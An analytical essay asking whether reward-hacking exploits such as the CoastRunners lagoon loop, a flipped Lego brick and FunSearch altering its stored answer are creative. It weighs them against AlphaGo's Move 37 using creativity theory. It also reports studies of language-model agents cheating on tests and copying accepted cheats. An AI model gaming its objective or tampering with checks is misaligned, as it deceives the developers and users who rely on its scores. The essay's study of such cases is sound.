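# Whether an optimizer's exploit is creative: judging it by the stated objective, the designer's intent or the field

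## How creativity is defined and what an exploit is

A programmer wanted a simulated robot to walk, but it learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) cites this as one of many cases in which a learning program satisfied its stated objective without doing what its designer intended.

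Most definitions of creativity require a product to be both new and valuable. The slide has some claim to be new, because nobody planned it. Whether it is valuable depends on the standard. It succeeded on the measure the program was optimizing, but it wasn't the walking robot the programmer wanted, and people who work on locomotion might apply a third standard. The question here is which of these standards, if any, should decide whether an exploit is creative. A related question is whether someone who calls exploits "uncreative by definition" has discovered something about them or only chosen a definition.

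An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high scores on a measure. Examples include reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward; artificial evolution, which breeds and selects candidate solutions; and a trained language model working on a scored task. The stated objective is the measure the designer wrote down, and the designer's intent is the outcome they wanted it to bring about.

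### The standard definition

Psychologists usually date their study of creativity from 1950, when J. P. Guilford, a specialist in mental measurement, made it the subject of his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. He defined a creative person as one who has novel ideas. As Still and d'Inverno recount in *A History of Creativity for Future AI Research*, his colleagues soon saw that novelty was not enough. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats an example from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, in which "7,363,474" is a highly original answer to the sum 12 + 12, but a wrong one.

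In 1953 Morris Stein defined a creative work as a novel one that a group at some point in time accepts as "tenable or useful or satisfying". Under this definition, whether a work is creative depends on who judges it and when. The psychologist Robert Weisberg's comparison of two painters shows how much the judgment of the same work can change over time. Vincent van Gogh died poor and unknown in 1890, and his paintings now hang in major museums. Ernest Meissonier won prizes at the Paris Salon every year but had faded into relative obscurity by the middle of the twentieth century.

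Stein also concluded that we have to separate the maker's internal frame of reference from the external one of the people who receive the product. A child who fixes a tricycle bell for the first time may go through much the same stages as an inventor, although the result is only a bell that works again. Later writers tended to drop this distinction, but *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham, 2023) makes it central again.

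The philosopher Margaret Boden added a third condition. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she counts an idea or an object as creative if it is "new, surprising, and valuable". She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological, or P-creativity) from ideas that are new in human history (H-creativity). An idea can be surprising in three ways: it may be unlikely, it may fit a familiar style of thinking in a way nobody had noticed, or it may have looked impossible until somebody had it. She thinks nobody could say how many meanings "valuable" has. Values vary between cultures and change over time, and she infers that many arguments about creativity are disagreements about value.

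In the same essay, Boden observes that an evolutionary art program can produce transformations without much trouble. It is harder to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to pick the best variants itself, so when she wrote, a human did the picking. She adds that in scientific work people can often write the criteria clearly enough for a program to apply them, as biochemists do when they search for new drug molecules. The word "often" matters because an optimizer's exploit appears when a program applies a criterion exactly as written and the criterion turns out to differ from the value it stood for.

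Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger did much to popularize the phrase "standard definition" in 2012, when they traced the definition's history and stated it as "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, quotes their admission that it does not specify who is to judge either quality. Colin argues that originality always depends on a context, meaning a group or history against which a thing is new, and that effectiveness always depends on a norm, meaning a goal or set of values. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, made a tool to get at food, and the tool was new to her and effective for her purpose. People who call van Gogh creative use the history of art as the context and the taste of connoisseurs as the norm, so he and Betty can both be creative, but in different senses of the word.

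So none of these definitions settles who should judge a work's value, or by what standard. Stein requires acceptance by a group but does not specify which group, or what it should want the work for. Boden requires value but thinks the word has more senses than anyone could list. Runco and Jaeger acknowledge that they leave the choice of judge open. A later definition by Jonathan Plucker and colleagues, quoted by Abraham, requires a product to be "useful as defined within a social context", but someone must still choose the context.

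With human makers the gap often matters little. Colin notes that one can ignore it when the maker's norms and society's are close enough to lead to similar judgments, and Betty both made the tool and wanted the food. With an optimizer, the designer has the goal but the procedure produces the solution, and it is at best unclear whether a program that adjusts a simulated robot's joints has any goal of its own. Abraham's proposal that a creative idea is both novel and "satisfying" is hard to apply for a similar reason, since the optimizer may not be capable of being satisfied.

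### What counts as an exploit

Krakovna and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Researchers also call this reward hacking. Their example is a student who copies the right answers to a homework assignment and learns nothing. An exploit is one solution that games a specification, such as the slide.

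The slide also shows that a designer's intent can be incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues trace the failure to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, and they suspect that designers seldom make such assumptions consciously and more likely never think about the detail. The programmer wanted walking and presumably had no view about interlocking legs until the robot did it. Saying that the slide violated the intent is therefore partly a claim about what the programmer would have said if asked.

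*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes two things that are both called reward hacking. In what it calls misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces a behaviour that scores well on the training reward but that the developers did not want to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task that a user has described to it in words, which goes against the user's intent. Task gaming need not come from a faulty training reward.

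The essay's example of task gaming is a response to a request for a haiku about nature, graded on syllable structure and the number of nature words. The first line repeats "tree" five times, the middle line consists of "sky", "river", "mountain" and "river" again, and the last line repeats "leaf" five times. Each line has the right number of syllables, and every word is a nature word.

Language-model agents still often produce exploits, though the rate depends heavily on the model and the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the independent evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents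 built from six leading models. When the instructions promised acceptance for any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) shows a wide range among the newest models. It reports a December test by the safety firm Gray Swan that found cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

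Many of these exploits fail the standard definition of creativity because they are not original, whatever their value. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. Copied exploits are not original either, and in Vaid's experiments 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves. The interesting dispute is about exploits that the optimizer found itself.

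### Proxy reward and true reward

Reinforcement learning allows a more exact account. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function attaches numbers to what happens. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work with two reward functions: the true reward, and a proxy that stands in for it during optimization. Hacking occurs when a rise in the proxy brings a fall in the true reward. Their formal definition calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

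$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the omission is safe, because no change that raises the proxy score can leave the owner worse off. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but those plans are worth 1 and 2 to the owner. The robot can then raise its score by switching to the plan that is worse for the owner.

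Safe omissions turn out to be rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof is short for policies that can take past events into account:

- Suppose neither reward is constant and the two never conflict. They then share a best policy and a worst policy, and a weighted coin tossed at the start can decide which of these to follow.
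- As the chance of the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the value on each reward climbs from its minimum to its maximum. Any policy π therefore equals the coin at some setting α on one reward and at some setting β on the other.
- If α and β differed, a coin set halfway between them would do better than π on one reward and worse on the other, which is exactly a hackable pair.
- So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

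For designers, this means that any objective that departs from the ranking they have in mind leaves room for an exploit. Skalse and colleagues stress that an optimizer will not necessarily find it, and they also show that harmless proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the hackability of a pair of rewards does not determine whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial or harmful.

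The definition's symmetry matters to the question of creative value. The two inequalities don't mark either reward function as the true one, so a person has to label them. If the attic-only reward were the true one and the three-room reward the proxy, the robot that left the attic for the bedroom and kitchen would be the one hacking the reward. Skalse and colleagues call the symmetry counter-intuitive, because their motivation distinguishes the proxy from the true reward.

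Other formal definitions of reward hacking also measure it against a true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. A case counts as hacking only if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say that their true reward captures "what developers actually want".

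This is a sensible choice for engineers who are trying to get what they want. But anyone who uses the formalism has already chosen intent as the standard, so they cannot cite an exploit's low true reward as independent evidence that intent was the right one. It is also unclear whether a true reward can always be defined. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses the concept only "to the extent" that one can define it well, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge critics who reject the assumption that a reward function can encode human values.

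### The argument that no exploit is creative

Put together, the standard definition and the definition of an exploit yield a short argument:

1. A product is creative only if it is valuable.
2. What an optimizer produces is valuable only if it serves the designer's intent.
3. An exploit does not serve the designer's intent.
4. So no exploit is creative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and step 3 is true by the definition of "exploit". The dispute is over step 2, although some writers, including Weisberg, also reject step 1.

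Step 2 depends on the designer's purpose being the only one that counts, and the standard definition does not require that. The step is plausible because people write objectives in order to get something, and a score without that result looks as worthless as the copied homework. But people regularly find value in things that nobody asked for. The slide was useless as walking, yet it exposed a fault in the simulator that a person repairing it would be glad to know about.

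Two philosophers have loosened the value condition in response to cases like an ingenious new method of torture, which seems creative but is certainly not good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), Paisley Livingston requires only that a creative product be an effective means to its intended end, and Berys Gaut requires only that it be good of its kind. Livingston's test is easy to apply to the torturer, because the same person devises the method and intends the end. To apply it to the sliding robot, we must first decide whether the intended end is the programmer's. If it is, step 2 gets some support. The result of Gaut's test depends on how we classify the slide, which is bad as a way of walking but may be rather good as a way of crossing a simulated floor.

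The argument is also separate from the claim that machines cannot create anything. Gaut and several others hold that only agents can be creative, so they don't call a snowflake or a sunset creative. Someone who applies that rule to optimizers will reject a proper walking gait as well as the slide. But Steps 1 to 4 are supposed to explain why an exploit is judged less creative than an ordinary solution from the same program.

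Step 2 judges value by the designer's intent, but the stated objective or the field could serve as the standard instead, and the haiku shows how the three differ. If the stated objective is the standard, a product is as valuable as its score, and the haiku is close to perfect. If the designer's intent is the standard, a product is valuable when it does what the designer wanted, and whoever asked for a haiku about nature presumably wanted one worth reading. If the field is the standard, a product is valuable when it is accepted by the people and institutions who decide what enters an area of work, a view that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi built into his systems account of creativity. For the haiku, the field would be poets and editors, and a magazine of experimental verse might conceivably print it.

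## The CoastRunners boat: a high score and no finished race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that got very high scores in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without racing. The game was part of their reinforcement learning experiments with Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring AI agents. Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

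Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well someone raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. But the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players. Clark and Amodei don't say whether those players were trying to score points or finish the race, and the margin is less impressive if they were racing.

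Krakovna and colleagues later described the points as a shaping reward, which designers add to guide learning towards the real goal, but in the original account the points were the game's own score. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, that researchers who trained programs on games conventionally used the in-game score as the reward. So the game's developers wrote the scoring rule, while the researchers wanted a racing benchmark. Both groups presumably had racing in mind, which makes the intent easier to identify than if their aims had differed.

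Dharna and colleagues also argue that analysing the reward function alone can't reveal this sort of fault. They think the program would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon.

### Scoring the loop with Simonton's formula

Judged by the score, the loop succeeded, and judged by what the researchers wanted, it failed. A formula from the psychology of creativity shows how much depends on that difference. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, defines the personal creativity of an idea as

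$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v),$$

where all the quantities run from 0 to 1.

- The initial probability, p, measures how readily the idea comes to the person solving the problem. It is 1 for an idea that comes first and at once, and 0 for one that doesn't come at all in the first session. Simonton calls 1 − p the idea's originality.
- The final utility, u, measures how well the idea works as a solution, from 0 for a useless one to 1 for one that satisfies every specified criterion.
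- The prior knowledge of that utility, v, measures how well the solver knew beforehand whether the idea would work. It is 0 for complete ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for well-founded certainty. Simonton calls 1 − v the surprise.

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes u more concretely as the proportion of usefulness criteria that the product meets. Thomas Edison, for example, needed a lamp filament that met several specifications, and the filaments he tested often failed one or more, such as durability.

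Because of the surprise term, two identical products can differ in creativity. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, discusses a water wheel that two men invented independently for the California gold mines of the 1870s. Hesse saw it as a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device and didn't bother to apply for a patent. Pelton started from a different point and got his key insight from a lucky accident with splashing water. The wheels were equally useful, but Simonton counts Pelton's as more creative because it surprised its inventor more.

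In the 2021 paper, Simonton defines all three parameters by the solver's own experience while solving the problem and sets aside what other people conclude later. A reinforcement learning program presumably has no such experience, so anyone who applies the formula to the boat needs substitutes. An untrained program works the controls more or less at random, so it was very unlikely to circle the lagoon in time with the targets, and p should be low. It also had no information about what the loop would earn, so v should be low too.

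Suppose that p = 0.05 and v = 0.1. These are invented numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones. Originality is then 0.95 and surprise 0.9, and their product is 0.855, so the creativity of the loop is 0.855 times whatever we put in for u:

- If the stated objective sets the utility, u = 1 and c = 0.855. That is about twice the 0.41 that Simonton gets in a worked example with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5.
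- If the designers' intent sets the utility, and intent means finishing the race, u = 0 and c = 0.
- If the designers had five criteria and the boat met only one of them, perhaps precise steering, u = 0.2 and c = 0.171.

With p and v fixed, people who disagree about the loop's value disagree by the same proportion about its creativity. Similarly, in Simonton's typology of ideas, an idea with low p and low v is creative if its utility is high, and "mind wandering or behavioral tinkering" if its utility is low. Changing the standard moves the loop from one category to the other, although the boat does exactly the same thing.

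If we take Simonton's emphasis on the solver literally and treat the program as the solver, his account points to u = 1, because the score was the only utility that ever affected the program's training. But in the 2012 paper Simonton allows that each criterion has at least two values, one from the creator and one from outside judges such as a patent examiner or the field at large, and says the final assessment depends on whose perspective one takes. By 2022 he complained that researchers often leave it unclear who is doing the assessing.

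Simonton's examples suggest that he doesn't equate utility with what an employer or client asked for. Karl Jansky was working on a radio antenna for Bell Telephone Laboratories when he discovered radio waves coming from the centre of the Milky Way. His superiors regarded further work on them as tangential to transatlantic communication, so other people created radio astronomy. Simonton presents this as true serendipity, in which someone recognizes the utility of a discovery only after making it. The boat's loop in the lagoon was just as irrelevant to the designers' project, but Jansky's discovery was useful to astronomy, while the loop has no obvious use beyond scoring points.

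An untrained program is very unlikely either to finish the race or to find the loop, and it has no prior information about what either would earn. If a program learned by trial and error to race properly, the formula's other two terms, p and v, would therefore be about as low as they are for the loop, and u would have to account for nearly all of the difference in creativity.

Clark and Amodei suggest learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. A program trained this way would be likely to finish from the start, and its training would give us good reason to expect that to work. If we again invent values and set p = v = 0.9 and u = 1, the creativity of its race is 0.01. So if intent is the standard, the loop scores zero because it is useless, and the imitated race scores almost zero because it is unoriginal. OpenAI would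 have preferred the race, but that doesn't show that the race is more creative.

A similar exploit in another game shows that originality, too, depends on who is judging. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. The real goal is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but success is so rare that a program rewarded only for that has nothing to learn from. A program that discovered this "camping" by itself would still have a low p in Simonton's personal sense, but the trick can't have stayed original for long to the organizers, who saw one program after another do it.

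### Why the formula multiplies

The second calculation gives zero because somebody set utility, u, to 0 and the formula multiplies originality, utility and surprise. A plain average of the three would give the loop (0.95 + 0 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.62.

In his 2012 paper, Simonton imagines an airplane made entirely of cinderblocks, which would be highly original but unable to fly, and someone inventing the wheel in the twenty-first century, which would be very useful but not at all new. He argues that adding originality and usefulness would rate both as extremely creative, whereas multiplying them gives each a score of zero. In 2021 he makes the same point with a perpetual motion machine, which cannot work and so cannot be creative, however ingenious it looks.

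Simonton's second reason is that highly creative ideas are rare. If the criteria were added, most ideas would be moderately creative, and highly creative ones would be about as common as uncreative ones. He finds this implausible because scientists mostly apply what they already know. When the criteria are multiplied, most ideas score near zero and a few score very high. This is a reasonable argument for a lopsided distribution, but it doesn't require a useless idea to score exactly zero. Cubing the average of the criteria would also make high scores rare, and it would still give the loop about 0.23.

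Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, accept the first reason but not the plain product. They object that the product turns two ratings of 0.5 into a creativity score of 0.25. They prefer a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratings and then takes a root, so that two ratings of 0.5 give 0.5. A zero on any criterion still makes the score zero, which they call "veto" logic. The three methods give the following results for the loop, with the same invented values of p and v and equal weights.

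| Standard used for u | u | Product | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 1 | 0.855 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| One of five criteria met | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.555 | 0.683 |
| Finishing the race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.617 |

The choice of method makes little difference when u is 1, but when u is 0.2, the same behaviour looks only weakly creative under the product and fairly creative under the other two methods. Critics and admirers of an exploit that gives the designer part of what they wanted could therefore agree on every rating and still disagree about the overall score.

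The veto also makes it easy to settle a dispute by adding a criterion. Kim and Runco consider an extended formula with a factor for intentionality or authenticity. They set that factor to zero for anything purely AI-generated, because they hold that algorithms have no creative intent of their own, and this makes the total zero. Under this formula, anything the program does is uncreative, whether it loops in the lagoon or races perfectly.

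Still, I would not conclude from the 0.62 that averaging is better. The cinderblock airplane is a good objection to averaging for anyone who thinks a creative thing has to work. But the airplane fails by every standard for an airplane, whereas the boat beat human players at what the program was trained to do. Simonton's example supports giving a useless idea a zero, but it leaves open whether the boat's loop is useless. He calls a new, surprising and useless idea "crazy" rather than creative, and a burning boat going round in circles fits that description well only if one ignores its score.

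### Good of its kind and good for someone

A defender of the loop might say that it is excellent of its kind, as a policy for scoring points in CoastRunners. Gaut's version of the value condition seems to allow this defense, since it requires only that a creative product be good of its kind.

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher P. T. Geach gives a logical test for distinguishing two kinds of adjective. A red book is a book and is red, so Geach calls "red" predicative. We can't split "big flea" into "it is a flea" and "it is big", because a flea is an animal and we would then have to call it a big animal. Geach calls adjectives like "big" attributive, because their meaning depends on the noun they go with. The paper's main thesis is that "good" and "bad" are always attributive.

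The boat's loop is a good policy for scoring points, and it is also a way of playing a racing game. By this test, it doesn't follow that the loop is a good way of playing a racing game, just as it doesn't follow that a big flea is a big animal. Critics of Geach reply that we sometimes call things good or bad without relying on a noun. For example, a person can think a nuclear missile is bad while agreeing that it works perfectly as a missile. But hardly anyone would call circling a lagoon in a video game good or bad in that absolute sense, so we need a noun to judge the boat whichever side is right.

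Something can also be good of its kind without being good for a particular person or group. The loop was a good scoring policy, but it was not good for researchers who wanted to measure racing. Anyone who read the benchmark score without watching the boat would have thought that the program raced better than people do. The researchers did get a memorable example of a faulty reward, but that benefit came from seeing the failure.

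The argument that no exploit is creative assumes that a product is valuable only if it serves the designer. Gaut's condition instead requires a product to be good of its kind. A torture method can be good of its kind even though the victim suffers, and by the same reasoning the boat's loop can be good of its kind even though it disappointed OpenAI. The cases differ because the torture method at least serves the torturer, while the loop doesn't obviously serve anyone, leaving aside whether the program has ends of its own. But Gaut's condition, as it stands, doesn't require a product to serve anyone.

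To Krakovna and colleagues, exploiting a loophole is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because it shows that the program can find new ways to achieve whatever objective it receives, but a problem for someone who wants a particular outcome in the world. OpenAI's experiment had elements of both aims. The benchmark was for testing learning systems, and the loop is good evidence that this one could learn to raise a score, but the researchers had chosen a racing game because they wanted to test racing.

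The value condition requires a product to be "good of its kind", but almost anything is good of some kind. If we can choose the kind after seeing the product, the condition rules out almost nothing. The cinderblock airplane would make a good roadblock, and "7,363,474" is a good example of a wrong answer to the sum 12 + 12. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once, before they have suffered enough for the torturer's purposes. It is a bad method of torture but could be called a good method of execution.

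Hills and Bird themselves, however, think that the failed device may be creative without being good in any way, provided that it is new and came about in the right way. If we follow them and drop u from Simonton's formula, the loop scores 0.855 regardless of what anyone wanted from it. The question is then whether reinforcement learning is the right way to produce something, which the boat's score doesn't help answer.

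Those who want to keep the value condition could accept only kinds of product whose standards somebody had set before the product existed. This rule excludes the roadblock and the method of execution, since nobody was trying to make either. It allows the loop as a scoring policy, because the researchers had made the score the program's reward before training began, and scoring points was the only task they gave it in a form it could use.

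Calling the loop "a good exploit" is a weaker defence. An exploit has to fail the designer's purpose, so grading the loop as an exploit treats its failure to race as a qualification. Similarly, in Geach's example, a good forgery of a banknote is not good money. People who look for security flaws have standards for exploits and can use the phrase as real praise. But Clark and Amodei were not looking for exploits, and the value condition would be close to empty if a product could meet it by being a fine example of what its designers did not want.

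As a scoring policy, the loop meets the condition, and the condition still excludes bad policies, such as circling the lagoon out of time with the targets and missing them. But this standard can't favour an intended solution over an exploit that scores higher. OpenAI reports that the loop beat any score a boat could get by completing the course normally, so even the best possible race is a worse scoring policy. If the two were equally original and surprising, the loop would also be more creative. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a reason to judge the loop as a way of racing rather than a way of scoring, and the obvious reason is that the researchers wanted the boat to race.

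## The flipped Lego block and AlphaGo's Move 37

If the boat's loop loses credit for creativity because the researchers wanted a race, an equally unexpected solution that gave its designers what they wanted should keep that credit. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At one end is a robot arm that turned a Lego brick over instead of stacking it. At the other is Move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo played in 2016 in a match it won against one of the world's best players.

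### The brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In their published table, the arm gets 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

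In the table, the brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the tabletop, which the researchers took to be possible only if the arm was holding it. At one point while designing the reward, they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to collect it by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick, and flipping the brick puts that face on top. They add that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

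The two accounts differ on how well the flip scored. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, flipping raises the bottom face by about the height of a brick. Stacking does the same if the bricks are equally tall, so the flip roughly ties with the intended solution. In the published table, however, a grasp earns a quarter of what a stack earns. The arm receives its reward at each of 150 time steps, so grasping alone can earn at most 37.5, whereas arms that stacked reliably averaged over 100. If those numbers applied when the flip appeared, it was a mediocre solution even by the stated objective, unlike the boat's loop, which outscored any normal race. Its main advantage was presumably that an untrained arm was more likely to find it by chance than to find stacking.

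### The move

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone that presses an opponent's stones down towards the edge of the board. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players learn very young to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, this looked like giving territory away, and it became clear only later in the game that the stone connected distant parts of the board and supported several weak groups.

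Silver recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office, remembers that their commentator paused, taken aback, and that the group was unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, at first found the move rather odd. He then called it beautiful and said, "It's not a human move," according to a Wired report excerpted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016). AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human would play it.

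In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis applies the standard definition of creativity to Move 37. He says anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but a move is truly creative only if it is also effective. Effectiveness is easier to test in Go than in most arts because every game has a winner, although one win is weak evidence of how effective a single move was.

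Lee's own Move 78 in the fourth game shows that even this test leaves room for dispute. DeepMind gives it the same one-in-ten-thousand odds as Move 37 and calls it just as inventive. Go Magic reports that stronger programs have since shown it should not have worked. AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after the move but then failed to find the right reply. So Lee won by hitting a blind spot in the program, somewhat as the arm exploited a mistake in the reward, and people named his move "God's Touch". But players are supposed to look for an opponent's blind spots, whereas Popov and colleagues didn't want the arm to exploit their mistake.

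Human play also improved after AlphaGo, which matters if the field sets the standard of value. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The study compared each move with the one a superhuman program chose in the same position, and scored it by how much lower its estimated chance of winning was. It also identified when each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other very strong programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier.

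In Shin and colleagues' regression, novel moves made before the programs arrived were on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points behind. Memorizing the programs' choices can't fully explain the overall improvement, because it remained when the researchers dropped the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which stage nearly every game is new.

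None of this isolates the effect of Move 37. Shin and colleagues treat the events of 2016 and 2017 as one change and leave open whether the programs caused the gains. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. It also describes a natural experiment in which Korean Army players without access to such a program did not improve significantly. Practice with the programs therefore probably mattered more than any single famous move. The evidence about Move 37 itself is Silver's testimony that players now find it reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

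### A spectrum without an objective dividing line

Krakovna and colleagues use the flip to show that the same exploit can be good news for someone testing a learning algorithm and a problem for someone who wants the bricks stacked. They blame the problem on the task specification, not the algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended outcome. Getting the intended outcome therefore depends more on the specification as the algorithm improves.

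They place novel solutions on a spectrum from undesirable, where the specification is wrong, to desirable, where it is right. But they admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

Anyone can tell a flipped brick from a stacked one, so the admission must be about the difficulty of judging the specification. A solution's place on the spectrum depends on how correct the specification was, and a specification is correct only relative to what somebody wanted. A video of the arm would not show whether the researchers had asked for a stack or an upturned brick. If they had wanted the brick upside down, the same movement would belong at the other end of the spectrum.

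Move 37 meets all three standards, so it can't show which one is right. Winning was both what AlphaGo's training rewarded and what DeepMind wanted, and Go players came to admire the move. But the move does show that serving the designer's intent is different from meeting the designer's expectations. DeepMind wanted to win, but nobody there seems to have expected a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A standard based on intent can still credit the move, as long as the intent concerns the outcome and not the method.

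Cases in the middle of the spectrum are harder to judge. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead a project that trained a program to control the hot plasma in a fusion reactor. The program kept the plasma stable partly by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and this put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the program had found a new control strategy, but they asked the team not to use it again because they were afraid something would break. The team successfully retrained the program without access to those coils.

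Here the program met its stated objective and produced the stable plasma everyone wanted. But it failed a condition that the physicists took for granted and nobody had written down, which was that the machine should survive. Whether we call the strategy a discovery or an exploit depends on how many of the physicists' unstated assumptions we include in their intent.

### One process, two products

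Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, argue that the same optimization process drives both breakthroughs and exploits. They write that optimization operates regardless of human intent and "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole."

This is true of AlphaGo and the Lego arm only in a loose sense. Both learned by trial and error from a reward, but AlphaGo began with a large collection of human games and then played against itself, while the arm began with random movements and used a different algorithm. Cases where a single system produced both kinds of result are better evidence. With a better-designed reward, Popov and colleagues' method eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

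FunSearch, another DeepMind system, matches the claim even more closely. Its language model writes and modifies programs, and an automatic evaluator scores what they do. It found unusually large cap sets (sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line), which gave the largest improvement in 20 years to a known lower bound on their size. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that it had also found where the computer stored the correct answer used for checking and altered that memory to make the answer easier to achieve.

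If creativity belongs to the process, it is hard to credit FunSearch for the cap sets and deny it any credit for the tampering. One could distinguish the cases by counting the reward as part of the process, since it shapes every step of learning. An arm trained on a faulty reward would then have gone through a different process from one trained on a good reward. That is a fair way to count processes, but the only relevant difference between the two is that one reward matched what the researchers wanted, so judging the process this way means judging by the designer's intent.

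In *The value of creativity*, a guest post on the philosopher Amy Kind's blog, Langkau proposes that we ascribe creativity separately to processes and to products. A child's drawing may come from a creative process even if it is neither new nor especially good, and a mechanical procedure may yield a creative product. Unlike Hills and Bird, Langkau keeps value as a core part of both kinds of creativity. The creative process probably has value in itself, which would explain why people recommend knitting and painting and treasure their children's bad drawings. A product's value depends on outside factors such as culture, taste, needs and interests. A new and surprising product without any value is what Kant called "original nonsense".

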